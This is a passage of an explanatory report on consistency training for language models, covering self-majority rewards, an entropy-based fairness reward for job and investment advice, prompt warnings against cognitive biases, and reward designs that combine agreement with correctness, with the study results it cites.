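Training helped greatly with the story endings. On the pronoun task, the model's answers ended up agreeing almost perfectly across formats, but many were still wrong. On word meanings, its answers became more consistent but less accurate. The Qwen model's majority answers were least reliable on three sets of questions, including word meanings. Hejabi and colleagues found that training raised agreement on all three without a real gain in accuracy.

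The training used no correct answers, but the researchers used them to choose which trained version to keep. A company without correct answers could not choose this way, so its results might be worse.

Longer training for consistency can undo early gains in accuracy. In a study by He and colleagues, a small Qwen model was trained on maths problems and rewarded for matching its own majority answer. On three maths competitions, it at first matched or beat a model trained with the correct answers. Later, its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The most stable settings only delayed the fall until about four passes through the training problems.

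He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's first preference, right or wrong. Two of the other three answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. Training on other problems that the model mostly got wrong also corrected the same two wrong answers. Training on wrong answers can therefore improve answers to other problems, but this test covered only two problems, and the model already tended to be most confident in the right answer to both.

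Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked three models' accuracy on individual problems as the models were trained on their own majority answers, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Across the models, 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. Most of the average gain came from the models more reliably solving problems they could already solve.

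Weaker models suffered most of the damage. On a set of competition problems, Llama 3.2 3B's average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, although it got worse on more than half of the problems. On the problems it ended up failing or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58% of votes at the start of training but almost none in the final third. A correct majority at the start therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will stay right. Qwen3-4B, which was already reliably right on about three quarters of the problems, got worse on only 0.8%.

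In this study, a falling flip rate was a warning sign, because the majority answers stopped changing between updates before average accuracy visibly fell. Lin and colleagues used this signal to limit the damage without knowing the correct answers. Their method gives less weight to unstable majority answers and a small reward to common minority answers, and it often skips problems on which the model's majority answer had changed and then settled. It more than halved the share of problems on which Llama got worse, but it does not show whether an answer that never changed is right.

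### Training for consistent business advice

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, applied consistency training to job and investment advice. They argue that companies need it because new employees should all get the same explanation of a policy, and customers the same warranty terms, however they phrase the question. They also mention legal risk, including a case in which a Canadian tribunal held a company liable for a chatbot's false statement, though consistency alone would not have prevented the false statement.

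The researchers used real questions from forums such as Reddit and Quora, each with a male and a female version. One asked which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI and ended with either "I am a boy" or "I am a girl". The small model Llama 3.2 1B wrote three answers to each version. A program then calculated the entropy of each answer:

entropy = −sum over all symbols of p × log p

where p is the share of the text that a symbol makes up. Entropy is higher when a text uses more symbols and uses them more evenly. The reward combined two scores, each scaled from 0 to 1:

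reward = α × entropy + β × (1 − entropy gap / largest gap)

with α and β adding up to 1. The first term was meant to reward informative answers, and the second to reward answers that were equally informative for men and women. GRPO then updated the model, for up to 250 steps in all. The table shows the average entropy before and after training:

| | Male version | Female version | p-value of the gap |
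|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, before | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
| Jobs, after | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investment, before | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
| Investment, after | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

Both gaps shrank, but neither was statistically significant before training. The tests also compare the male and female versions, rather than the model before and after training. Of the 51 individual questions for which Prabhune and colleagues list results, three had a significant gap before training and two did afterwards. Chance alone would produce two or three. One of the three original gaps, on a question about a public-sector career, was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005), and it nearly disappeared after training.

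A more basic problem is that entropy does not depend on what an answer recommends. "Buy bonds, not shares" and "buy shares, not bonds" contain the same words and letters, so they have the same entropy. A model that gave the first answer to men and the second to women would get the full consistency score. The study did not measure whether the advice was correct, and it compared the advice given to men and women only in an example. Prabhune and colleagues say that such questions often have no clear right answer, and acknowledge that entropy may miss some of what users mean by consistency.

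### Warning a model about bias

Adding a warning to the prompt takes much less work than training, but its effect depends on the bias. Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026) describes a study by Zaynab Shahid, *Cognitive Mirrors*, in which three open models answered questions with and without a preamble that named a bias, defined it and told the model to resist it. Describing a choice as a gain raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points without the warning and 54 with it. Estimates were 1.9 times as large after a high irrelevant number as after a low one without the warning, and 1.6 times as large with it. That reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.15), but with only ten scenarios per bias, the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

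Giving the model a specific task may work slightly better. Kraishan told seven models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced the influence of irrelevant numbers in all five cases tested, but only by 1.5% of the answer scale on average, and the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). The DeFrame method of Lim and colleagues also gives the model a task, which is to rewrite the question in the opposite frame.

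Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that instructions against bias strongly reduced three older models' preference for the first option, with scores 40.5 points higher on a scale where 100% means that position has no effect. The instructions barely changed biases caused by how information was presented, and accuracy on judgment problems such as anchoring and sunk costs was 4.4 points lower. These figures compare a neutral prompt with a biased one, so some of the 40.5 points may reflect harm done by the biased prompt. The contrast may arise because a model can follow "ignore the order" directly, whereas "don't rely on past examples" could also make it discard useful evidence.

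*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models marked down work for its writing style even though the prompt explicitly told them not to penalise grammar, spelling or informal language.

Instructions not to discriminate can reduce the gap between groups and still distort decisions. Brian Christian and Matan Mazor, in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B 65 decisions about people, with and without the person's race and gender. The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from the answers they gave without this information, measured in log odds:

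| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

The instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men without an instruction and women when told to decide as if it did not know the applicant's gender. An instruction that raised every applicant's chance of success equally would also increase the distance in the table, so a larger distance does not always mean less fair decisions.

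Removing the information works better than asking a model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor let the models send an edited version of the case to a fresh copy of themselves, which could not use any details removed from it. However, when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of these requests. A company could remove such details with ordinary software before giving the application to the model, although other facts in it may still indicate race or gender.

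### What to reward and test besides agreement

To reduce errors as well as variation, the reward needs some information about which answer is right. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards similar answers to paraphrases and adds a reward for accuracy when the correct answer is known. A simple version would be

reward = correctness + λ × share of answers that agree

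where correctness is 1 or 0. In the 60/40 example, a right answer earns 1 + 0.4λ and a wrong one earns 0.6λ. Training favours the right answer only if λ is below 5. With a λ below 1, it would do so however rare the right answer was, as long as the model sometimes gave it.

Rewarding agreement across wordings may add little once the reward includes correctness. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), an agreement bonus had no effect at first because the training compared answers only within each wording. All right answers in a group earned one reward and all wrong answers another, so the bonus could change only the gap between the two, and GRPO removed the size of that gap by dividing by the standard deviation. When the researchers compared answers across wordings instead, one of two training runs improved, but runs vary enough for this to be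 chance.

For inventory orders, a program can generate practice cases and calculate the best order for each. Where the best answer is unknown, the reward can still include sensitivity tests, which check whether the decision moves in the direction it should when an input changes. If the decision depends on how much risk the company wants to take, the company has to choose that level of risk before training.

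The variants also determine which biases a reward can reduce. Training on paraphrases that keep the applicant's name does not penalise a preference for men. Training on Prabhune and colleagues' male and female versions could penalise it if the reward compared the recommendations themselves. A model could still treat men and women equally and make wrong decisions, so the reward would also need cases where the right decision is known.

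The company should test the model before and after training on new cases with known answers, and count how many it gets wrong under every wording. In the 60/40 example, this number would rise as the flip rate fell to zero. Testing with new paraphrases alone might not reveal these added errors, because Hejabi and colleagues found that higher agreement carried over to prompt formats not used in training.
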